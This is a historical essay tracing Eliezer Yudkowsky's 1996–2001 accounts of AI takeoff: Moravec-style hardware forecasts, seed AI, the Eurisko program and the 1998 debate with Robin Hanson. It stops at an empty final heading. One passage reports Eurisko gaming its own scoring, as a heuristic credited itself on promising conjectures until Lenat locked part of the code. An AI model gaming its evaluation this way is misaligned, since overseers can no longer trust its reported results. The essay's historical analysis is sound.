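# From hardware dates to program design: Eliezer Yudkowsky's accounts of AI takeoff, 1996 to 2001

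## Background: brain estimates, Moore's law and self-improving programs

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means an AI's rise from roughly human ability, or less, to ability far above any human's. A hard takeoff is a very fast one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, began publishing his ideas about takeoff in 1996, when he was a teenager with a web page. By 2001 he was writing for a research institute he had helped to found. At first he used the growth of computer speed to predict when advanced AI would arrive. Later he treated advanced AI mostly as a problem of program design, though he always counted hardware among the requirements.

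Forecasts of human-level AI depend on whether the main obstacle is slow hardware or not knowing how to write the program. If it is hardware, programs as intelligent as people will follow soon after machines match the brain's computing power, and a forecaster can read an approximate date off the trend in computer speed. If nobody knows how to write the program, a faster machine only runs an inadequate program faster, and the trend can't be used to predict a date. The answer also affects where someone trying to build such a program should spend money, and how sudden the change might be. If the program comes last, machines that can run it well may already be plentiful when someone finishes it, a situation that later writers call a hardware overhang.

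Speed and program quality can also substitute for each other to some extent. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a long proposal for building an advanced AI, Yudkowsky (1999) used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. He believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second, and Garry Kasparov two, when it beat him as world champion, and joked that it was therefore about a billionth as smart as Kasparov. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is nearer 200 million positions a second.) At least in chess, a crude method on very fast hardware had matched a far better method on a slow brain.

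### Moore's law and the speed of a brain

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, who observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Writers on AI in the 1990s used the name more loosely, for a regular doubling of computing speed, and they used different intervals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that processor speed doubled every eighteen months, and that until about fifteen years earlier it had doubled every two years. Yudkowsky's texts contain both figures.

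The choice matters to anyone who wants a date. If the trend holds, the wait for a computer of a given speed is

years = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available).

Suppose a program needs a machine a million times faster than any that exists. That is about 20 doublings, which would take 30 years at eighteen months each or 40 years at two years each.

The usual unit for such comparisons is operations per second, or ops, where an operation is one elementary step such as an addition. A figure for the brain in ops is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work, since the brain itself does not execute instructions. The estimate depends on how closely the program has to copy the brain. Simulating every neuron separately would take about 10^17 ops, according to one estimate from the 1990s. If efficient code can replace whole circuits of neurons, 10^14 might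 be enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached roughly that figure by scaling up from the retina.

Those two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is only ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years. With steady doubling, mistakes about the brain change a hardware-based forecast fairly little, but the forecast can still fail if the fast machines arrive and nobody can write the program.

A brain and a computer with equal total ops can also work very differently. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) contrasted the brain, whose "few hundred billion 200-hertz neurons" (later counts put the number near 86 billion) work in parallel, with processors that do only a few things at once but run at a billion cycles a second. He concluded that an AI with all the abilities of a human would in practice be well past human level, because it could combine them with fast, exact computation.

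### Seed AI

Yudkowsky expected a *seed AI* to be the kind of machine that would pass human ability. In *Re: AI*, a letter to an email list dated 24 November, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (the way its parts fit together). The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky specified that it begins less intelligent than a human and keeps redesigning itself until it is transhuman (more intelligent than any human). He called the technological creation of a transhuman intelligence the *singularity*.

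In the 1999 letter, Yudkowsky also wrote that the cycle would end either at the limit of the available hardware or at the level of intelligence needed to create nanotechnology, by which he meant machinery that builds things molecule by molecule and so could supply new infrastructure quickly. His early definition therefore included hardware, even though the process consists of changes to a program. The current definition in the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the community site he later founded, does not mention hardware. It describes an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, and it ties a successful takeoff to adequate starting conditions.

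In 1998 Yudkowsky mostly wrote that an AI would "Transcend", and occasionally called the process a "takeoff". By the time of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson, the slang word for a very fast takeoff was "foom".

### Eurisko

For evidence about self-improving programs, Yudkowsky usually turned to Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, that combined and altered concepts from set theory using several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. AM got as far as prime numbers, but then the share of its new concepts that were worthwhile fell from 62.5% to under 10%, the journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Lenat thought this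 happened because heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic that AM had arrived at, so Eurisko would have to produce new heuristics as well as new concepts.

Eurisko therefore stored each heuristic like any other concept, as a record with labelled slots, so that heuristics could operate on heuristics. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that the early results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part. Some of these parts were over a page of code, and an arbitrary change to a page of code almost always breaks it. Over six years he divided these blocks among many small slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Changes to a single slot then began to produce rules that made sense.

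In one of his examples of this cycle, a heuristic that recommended generalizing any operator with a long record of success led Eurisko to generalize H12, a much-used rule. The program did this by replacing an AND in one of the rule's conditions with an OR. The new version passed its first test of relevance much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko therefore deleted it and generated several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It permanently kept one that forbade replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic.

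Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game whose players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Lenat won with Eurisko's design of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. He won again in 1982 under changed rules. By then he had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, checking the results about every twelve hours to remove heuristics he thought bad and reward those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and acknowledged that its discoveries were mostly loopholes in the game's rules, with little bearing on real naval design.

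Eurisko's self-modification was limited. Lenat had represented its control procedure as data so that the program could rewrite it, but the rewrites always produced bugs. One new heuristic got almost the maximum score just by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any promising conjecture. To stop this, Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying a small part of its code. In mathematics, Eurisko found 11 valuable new heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

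Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected processor time to be the ultimate limit on Eurisko, which ran for several thousand hours across half a dozen subjects. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they concluded that the program was instead limited by its lack of the huge stock of everyday knowledge that people use when they learn anything new. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, made the same point by comparing Eurisko with a six-year-old child, who knows vastly more. Lenat was judging his own program, and the conclusion suited his next project, Cyc, an attempt to enter that everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. But he had first expected hardware to be the limit and then changed his mind, which makes his conclusion somewhat more credible.

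In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky instead faulted Eurisko for being unable to program new domains, so that it could adjust the abilities it had but not write itself new ones. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he nevertheless called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. He based this judgment on Lenat's papers. As he remarked, the source code was not available, so other programmers could not run Eurisko and see how much of the work Lenat had done himself.

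### Yudkowsky, the Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was born in 1979, according to the wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, so he was about seventeen when he wrote his first page on the singularity. He had found the idea in a book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he read Vinge's remark that human history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down, and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published *Staring into the Singularity*. By 1998 he thought he had got large chunks of it wrong.

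He announced the page on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were a group of technological optimists around the philosopher Max More, interested in life extension, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human intelligence. Their list was one of the few places where people argued about these subjects in detail, and it shaped Yudkowsky's writing. More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that a jump to something far more intelligent would follow immediately. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, credited this challenge with prompting his first long account of how a seed AI might work.

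*The Plan to Singularity* proposed a nonprofit organization to pay for this work. Yudkowsky and others created it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The texts and their dates

The main record of his views in these years consists of the following texts.

- *Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced on 18 November 1996. A later copy is Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001.
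- *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he released on 7 September 1998 as a temporary version, about half complete. A second version followed.
- *Singularity Analysis* (1998), his reply to More and other critics.
- Letters to the Extropians list, from 1996 onward.
- *The Plan to Singularity* (1999 to 2000). The surviving copy is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001.
- Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters of the singularity have in common. It has the date 1 January 2000, but he revised it on 19 April 2001.
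- Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work of 2001 on how to give an AI benevolent goals, which MIRI later reissued under its own name.

Several of these dates need care because Yudkowsky revised his web pages in place, so a surviving copy may contain wording written a year or more after the date at the top. The clearest example is *The Plan to Singularity*, which argues in its main text for founding an institute, while in notes added later Yudkowsky says that the institute exists and that much of the plan is obsolete. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he says that "the invention of Friendly AI" had complicated his earlier opinions, a remark that may well date from the 2001 revision.

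The 1996 page presents a similar difficulty. The 2001 copy opens with computing speeds that double every two years, but Yudkowsky (1998) referred to an eighteen-month doubling time in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, where he defended a passage that Hanson had quoted from the page. He may have changed the page's figure between 1998 and 2001, or he may have used the more common figure in his letter. The letters are safer evidence of what he thought on a particular day, since the list's archive shows when he sent each one.

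## The view that hardware sets the date, 1996

In November 1996 Yudkowsky wrote to a stranger that the singularity would come in about 2025. He calculated the year from an estimate of the brain's computing power, the speed of existing computers and how long that speed took to double. Such a forecast is *hardware-timed*. Yudkowsky gave his version in six lines of the letter, and the full case for the method comes from Hans Moravec, who had been making such forecasts for twenty years.

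### From the retina to the brain

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he wrote programs that judged depth from pairs of images, and the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow to run them in real time. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He thought this gap was distorting AI research because researchers spent their time looking for computational shortcuts that might not exist.

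Moravec later based the estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The fullest version, in his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), has four steps.

1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It updates them about ten times a second.
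2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14.

Moravec measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and wrote the last figure as 100 million MIPS. The estimate is so rough that an instruction and an operation can be treated as equivalent.

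In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec's answer was ten times lower. He started from the same 10^9 for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 ops. He still used that figure in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991), where he equated it to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), he explained that he switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

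Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and he admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure depends on efficient code that replaces groups of about a thousand neurons.

The choice of the retina is the easiest part of the method to criticize. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange with several critics, the neural-network researcher Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He estimated 10^16 from the number of connections between groups of cortical neurons and how often they fire. Moravec granted that the retina is untypical, and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent for one.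 He also thought his figure for the brain could instead be too high, because evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into other tissue to keep it thin and transparent.

Other methods gave estimates similar to his or higher. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the brain's power supply. If signalling uses about 10 watts, and a nerve impulse uses 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel a millimetre and meets about one synapse in that distance, the brain can perform at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gave 10^16, and an estimate based on the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16. Part of the spread comes from the units, since passing one impulse across a synapse is less work than an addition.

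Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A general-purpose computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 ops, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took Deep Blue's narrow win as support for the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, the fraction would have been a three-hundredth, which would have sounded about as plausible.

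Moravec's date depended on the price of computing as well as its speed. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he saw no reason why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he asked when the hardware would cost about as much as a personal computer. In 1988 he projected that 10^13 ops would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. In 1998 he expected 10^14 ops in home computers before 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold, but the date had hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than before. By his count, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

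### Why programs would keep pace

Moravec believed that the programs would arrive at about the same time as the hardware, because in his experience AI had improved at the same pace as its researchers' computers. In robot vision, a program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS. With 10 MIPS it could track a complicated grey patch, as smart bombs do, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road.

This explanation also accounted for the field's long run of disappointing results. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Budgets had shrunk, and researchers who once had computers costing millions were using $10,000 workstations. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to recognize speech and read handwriting, and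 robots drove across the United States.

Chess was the main exception to the freeze. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout, for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily over the forty years before one defeated the world champion. Moravec credited this progress to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. The contrast with the rest of AI is his best evidence, since programmers of the same generation did well only where they had fast hardware.

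Moravec had already given the reason in 1978. On a fast machine a researcher can try many crude schemes and learn from the results, whereas on a slow one the program has to be nearly optimal before it does anything. He compared this with the history of flight, in which theory advanced most once people had poor aeroplanes to experiment with, and wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." He also argued that the trial and error required must be finite, because evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, counting the failures.

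Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, disagreed. He replied to an early draft in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He doubted that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, although he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec remembered him joking that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy's account was *design-limited*, meaning that the missing ingredient was the right program.

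Robin Hanson made the same point in the 1998 exchange. He argued that progress had followed hardware in subjects such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by processing speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, and Moravec had given no reason to expect progress on those problems to follow hardware. Hanson also asked why funders should not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest if computing power was so decisive.

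Moravec answered with a model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, and the price of computing halves every year. Each computer reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funders dismiss half the researchers and double the computing power of the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through the trial and error in that time. He called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the day, and agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it.

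He conceded a good deal here. In the model, AI needs both a certain amount of human design work and a certain hardware speed, so the hardware sets the date only if there are enough people to finish the design work before the hardware is fast enough. Hanson replied that completing the model would require knowing how many trials the job needs and how that number depends on the number of researchers, neither of which anyone knew.

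### Hardware as a minimum

The narrower claim that human-level AI will not come before brain-equivalent hardware is easier to defend. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) thought it "probably foolish" to expect a machine of human intelligence until computers were as powerful as a brain. He mentioned the far-fetched possibility that someone could build a human equivalent on weaker hardware by letting it think slowly. He thought it much likelier that developing the software would take many false starts, and that the machines would therefore arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

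Even the minimum was in dispute. Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, so computers might fall short by a factor of up to ten billion. At 18 months per doubling, closing that gap would take about 50 years. Vinge added that if this second minority was right, the singularity might never come, because hardware progress could stall before machines could take over hardware design.

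Nick Bostrom made the most careful calculation of this type, a year after Yudkowsky's. For his upper figure in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, to get roughly 10^17 ops. His lower figure was Moravec's 10^14. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. From there, he expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The earlier year in each range assumes that computing power doubles every 12 months, and the later year assumes every 18. He thought AI researchers might wait up to ten more years to use such machines.

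Bostrom estimated separately when the software would be possible. He guessed that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until about 2012, to learn enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about the same year. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had set out the case *for* superintelligence arriving in the first third of the century, and that he personally thought it less than 50% likely by 2033.

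### The argument on the Extropians list

Yudkowsky's version began as a reply to Hanson, who had pointed out that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. On 16 November 1996, in the thread *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky answered that computing power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the ever-faster researchers experience them. He called this "recursive Moore's Law" and claimed that it could outpace the growing difficulty of any task.

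Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step from two years to two subjective years needs an argument.

Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, answered "Not true" to the first premise, that computer power doubles every two years, because the industry was already in "the saturation zone". Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising, and chip designers were hiding this with caches and other devices that made machines unpredictable and hard to program well. Leitl expected one more jump when massively parallel computers became common, then a halt at the physical limits of chip-making until nanotechnology arrived. He also doubted that users gained much from the speed they had, since larger programs used it up. His home computer of two generations earlier had started in about a second. He rated a current workstation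 as the equivalent of only about 100 neurons running in real time. By that measure, matching a brain of 10^11 neurons would take a billion workstations, or 30 doublings of one workstation's power.

Leitl's objection failed as a forecast of total computing power. Bostrom recorded in his postscripts that the fastest supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops by October 2005, a doubling about every 13 months since the machine of December 1997. But the growth came mostly from using more processors at once, as Leitl had expected of the next jump, and his point about memory still holds. If processors spend much of their time waiting for data, a count of operations per second overstates the computing power a program gets, and an estimate of the brain's computing power in ops doesn't account for this.

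### The letter of 28 November

Ten days after Leitl's message, Yudkowsky wrote to someone whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology, and the letter is in the list's archive. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, included a "Quick Intro To The Singularity". In it he put the brain at 10^17 ops, current computing power at 10^12 and the doubling time at 18 months, and concluded that the singularity would come in approximately 2025. He did not show the steps between, but they are easy to supply:

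- speed-up needed: 10^17 ÷ 10^12 = 100,000
- doublings: log₂(100,000) = 16.6
- waiting time: 16.6 × 1.5 years = 24.9 years

This puts brain-equivalent hardware in late 2021, counting from November 1996. Yudkowsky then added three years, the total time for doublings that take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on once the computers do the research themselves. This gives a date of late 2024, or about 2025.

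Yudkowsky used Moravec's method, but his figure for the brain's computing power was ten thousand times the one Moravec had published in 1988. He gave no source for it. It matches the figure Bostrom later derived for simulating every neuron separately, and is above the top of Merkle's range. The first row of the table is Yudkowsky's forecast. The other two rows recalculate the date using Moravec's estimates, with everything else in the letter unchanged. Neither Yudkowsky nor Moravec made these recalculations.

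| Brain estimate | Speed-up needed | Doublings | Years | Hardware ready | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 ops (Yudkowsky, 1996) | 100,000 | 16.6 | 24.9 | late 2021 | late 2024 |
| 10^14 ops (Moravec, 1998) | 100 | 6.6 | 10.0 | late 2006 | late 2009 |
| 10^13 ops (Moravec, 1988) | 10 | 3.3 | 5.0 | late 2001 | late 2004 |

So the forecast moves by fifteen to twenty years depending on whose estimate of the brain's computing power is used. It also depends on the doubling time. With Yudkowsky's own estimate of 10^17 and the two-year doubling time he had used twelve days earlier, the hardware would be ready in 2030 and the singularity would now come four years after that, in 2034.

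Moravec also expected the hardware in the 2020s, despite his much lower estimate of the brain's computing power, because he started from a slower machine. Yudkowsky started from 10^12 ops, about the speed of the fastest supercomputer in the world, and needed a 100,000-fold improvement. Moravec started from the cheap computers that run ordinary AI programs, which he put at 500 MIPS, or 5 × 10^8 ops, in 1998, and needed a 200,000-fold improvement. The forecasts agree because the differences in brain estimate and starting machine happen to cancel, so their agreement is no reason to trust either of them more.

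Yudkowsky did not put much weight on the calculation, though he seems to have been confident that a singularity was near. He told his correspondent flatly that human history would end in less than thirty years, but a few lines later he called the arguments "totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. In other words, exponential growth normally runs into limits, but researchers who become more intelligent might do better than the trend.

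For the longer argument, he referred his correspondent to *Staring into the Singularity*, whose original text seems to be lost. In the LessWrong thread *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a reader looking for it found nothing older than a copy updated in 2000. The opening that people usually quote, in which the numbers meet in 2021, comes from a later revision. Laurel Papworth (2005) quoted it in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

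The earliest surviving wording is in a message to the Extropians list of 18 September 1998, in which Hanson (1998), *Singularity*, quoted the page as it then stood. On that page Yudkowsky predicted that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035, more than a decade later than his letter implied. Hanson doubted the premise that the speed of progress depended on the amount of thinking devoted to it. If it did, he argued, doubling times should have shortened as more people went into computer research, but over the previous half-century they had not shortened in proportion. Yudkowsky answered the same day that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument", and that nothing justified assuming that the eighteen-month doublings would go on for ever. Hanson replied that it was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages.

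## The view that program architecture decides, above a minimum of hardware, 1998

Yudkowsky could use Moore's law to estimate when computers would match the brain, but not to answer people who doubted that a human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. He met that doubt in September 1998, in a public discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity. Hanson, who organized the discussion, writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to write comments, thirteen did so, and Vinge replied to them. An open debate on the Extropians list followed, from 6 to 20 September.

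### Max More's doubt

In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), More granted that faster hardware would make a human-level AI think faster. But he argued that it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. Human scientists had not managed to raise their own intelligence, and More saw no reason why AIs of the same ability should do better. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

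Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, doubted that hardware alone would help. He wrote that if a computer could already model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times the speed and memory would only produce a lot of very fast insects, unless someone found better design methods.

In his own comment, Yudkowsky asserted that self-improvement would take off "on a software level". He said this might take a fraction of a second and start from a program far less intelligent than a human, but the 1,500-word limit left him little room to argue for it. He thought More's comment was the best objection in the collection, because it raised a question about cognitive science and so had an answer. He began to list the properties of a seed AI that would affect that answer, then decided the list needed its own page.

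The list became *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky announced on 7 September. It is a design for a program, with sections on modules for particular subjects, symbols and memory, causality and goals, and self-awareness. None of the section titles in the announcement concerns hardware. About an hour later he announced *Singularity Analysis*, in which he drew conclusions from the design. He then posted extracts from the analysis to the mailing list in *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), his direct reply to More.

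### Power, efficiency and intelligence

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky described the progress of a seed AI with three quantities. *Power* is the raw speed of its hardware, *efficiency* is how well its code uses that speed, and *intelligence* is the ability that results. In his letters he usually called efficiency "optimization" and gave a test for it. If two programs find the same solution in the same time, the one that needs half the processing power or memory is more optimized. He admitted that intelligence had no such definition, and could suggest only measuring it on particular tasks, such as writing programs or engineering molecules.

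Power and efficiency together determine intelligence. Intelligence in turn raises efficiency, because a more intelligent AI is better at optimizing its own code. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run, because the AI has only the machine it runs on, or at most the whole Internet, and Moore's law adds to this only over months. Power rises sharply only when the AI is intelligent enough to advance technology, for example by improving circuit design. Until then, the AI can improve itself only by changing its code.

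Suppose that a gain in intelligence allows the AI to make its code more efficient, and that the better code produces a second gain in intelligence. What happens next depends on the ratio of the second gain to the first:

r = (efficiency gained per unit of intelligence) × (intelligence gained per unit of efficiency).

Yudkowsky concentrated on the first factor, which he called de/di, and did not write out the ratio itself. When de/di is close to zero, extra intelligence produces hardly any extra efficiency, the gains die away, and the AI has reached a *bottleneck*. At the *Transcend Point*, each gain in intelligence produces enough efficiency for a further gain that is equal or greater, or at least large enough to keep the process going. The ratio r has then risen to about 1.

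Yudkowsky thought an AI might get past some bottlenecks by running longer. If it ran ten times as long, it could make wider and deeper searches, as if it had ten times the power and a tenth of the speed. This would not be enough if the cause of the bottleneck lay deep in the program's architecture.

### The architecture bottleneck

Yudkowsky expected that the main obstacle would be getting an AI to understand its own architecture. An AI that does not understand how its parts fit together can still make each part faster, but the gains soon run out. In a letter of 27 September, he wrote that running an optimizing compiler on an optimizing compiler "doesn't go to infinity". (A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler looks for faster instructions.) Faster code helps a seed AI only if the AI can use the computing power it saves to become more intelligent.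 To do that, it has to write new abilities or design a better architecture, both of which require it to understand the architecture it already has.

Yudkowsky therefore guessed that architecture was the Transcend Point, and that an AI that got past it would "go all the way". His precedent was Eurisko, which could not program new domains for itself. That is evidence of a bottleneck at that stage, but not of his further claim that no serious bottleneck comes afterwards. He said he did not put much weight on that claim.

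He expected no halt at human level because a human-level AI would program much better than a human. People have a visual cortex, which lets them rotate a shape in their heads without calculating, but they have nothing similar for code. An AI could have a module for code, and could watch large pieces of its program run and find the errors.

Yudkowsky also restated More's objection in a form he found more troubling. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and perhaps minds of every kind get stuck there. This idea fit a principle of his own, Algernon's Law, which holds that evolution would already have made any simple, large improvement to human intelligence that carried no disadvantage. He answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes produce the process that does the wiring, and human intelligence has no part in it, so one can infer little from the human level about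 where a mind that rewrites itself would stop. He added that extra neurons would easily improve a human ability, and that brains had stopped growing because they use so much of the body's energy. His only evidence for the claim about neurons was what he had witnessed personally, and he conceded that the claim was difficult to prove. The first part of his answer holds without that claim, but it only removes a reason to expect an AI to stop at human level and does not show that the AI would continue.

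### The minimum of power

Hardware still mattered a great deal in this account. Yudkowsky wrote that the Transcend Point "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power", and that raw power might influence the outcome as much as all the complexities of architecture. A superintelligence might be able to write a self-improving program for a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, but he thought that probably no human or seed AI could. He also thought that changing the amount of power might create a bottleneck almost anywhere along the way.

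In one of his cases More turns out to be right for a while. If human programmers write more efficient code than the process that wires the brain, a seed AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It would then have no power to spare, and it might be no better than its creators at making code efficient. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computer speed, before it broke through. He set the upper limit at ten years. At eighteen months per doubling, ten years is 6.7 doublings, or about a hundredfold increase, so in this case the AI escapes because of Moore's law. (He also considered the opposite case, in which the first seed AI needs a hundred times the brain's power.)

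Yudkowsky also allowed that in speech recognition the principles had been right and progress had been slow because computers were not powerful enough. Hanson gave hardware a larger role. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted on 23 September, Hanson argued that researchers had found most of the big ideas early, that the main change for AI programs was now better hardware, and that some big ideas had to wait for enough computing power to test them.

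Vinge, who had based his dates on hardware in 1993, now took the difficulty of software very seriously. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he considered a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that there would be no singularity because people would never learn to manage complexity in software.

### History or design as evidence

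In his comment for the colloquium, Hanson developed his 1996 objection that becoming smarter might get harder. He described an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If every improvement were equally hard, each would take less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. But Hanson argued that a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. As historical examples, he noted that average IQ scores had risen at a steady pace over the century, and that Moore's law had not sped up even though computer aids had made engineers more capable for decades.

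When he asked what Yudkowsky's forecast rested on, if not a comparison with cases like these, Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the thing and was describing how he thought it would work. He saw no true precedent in nature, because evolution had improved humans, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He still claimed some support from history. He wrote that AI research consisted of a few big successes among many useless failures, and that human evolution had consisted of long stable periods and sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

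Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights had produced most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky then stated five of them in about a sentence each, and pointed out that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. This is a fair reply about the page, but Yudkowsky thereby granted that the short version is of little use without years of study, which was much of Hanson's point.

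Hanson also argued that human cultures do improve themselves, since each generation can change what it teaches the next, and that the great transitions of history had been jumps in the *rate* of growth. The Cro-Magnon population, for example, did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that the Cro-Magnons were a different kind of case, because evolution had made them more intelligent and their intelligence had not then increased itself. If so, the example, which he had introduced himself, is not evidence for his forecast either, and the forecast rested on his own model of a program that nobody had built.

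### Hanson's equations and the fixed-power example

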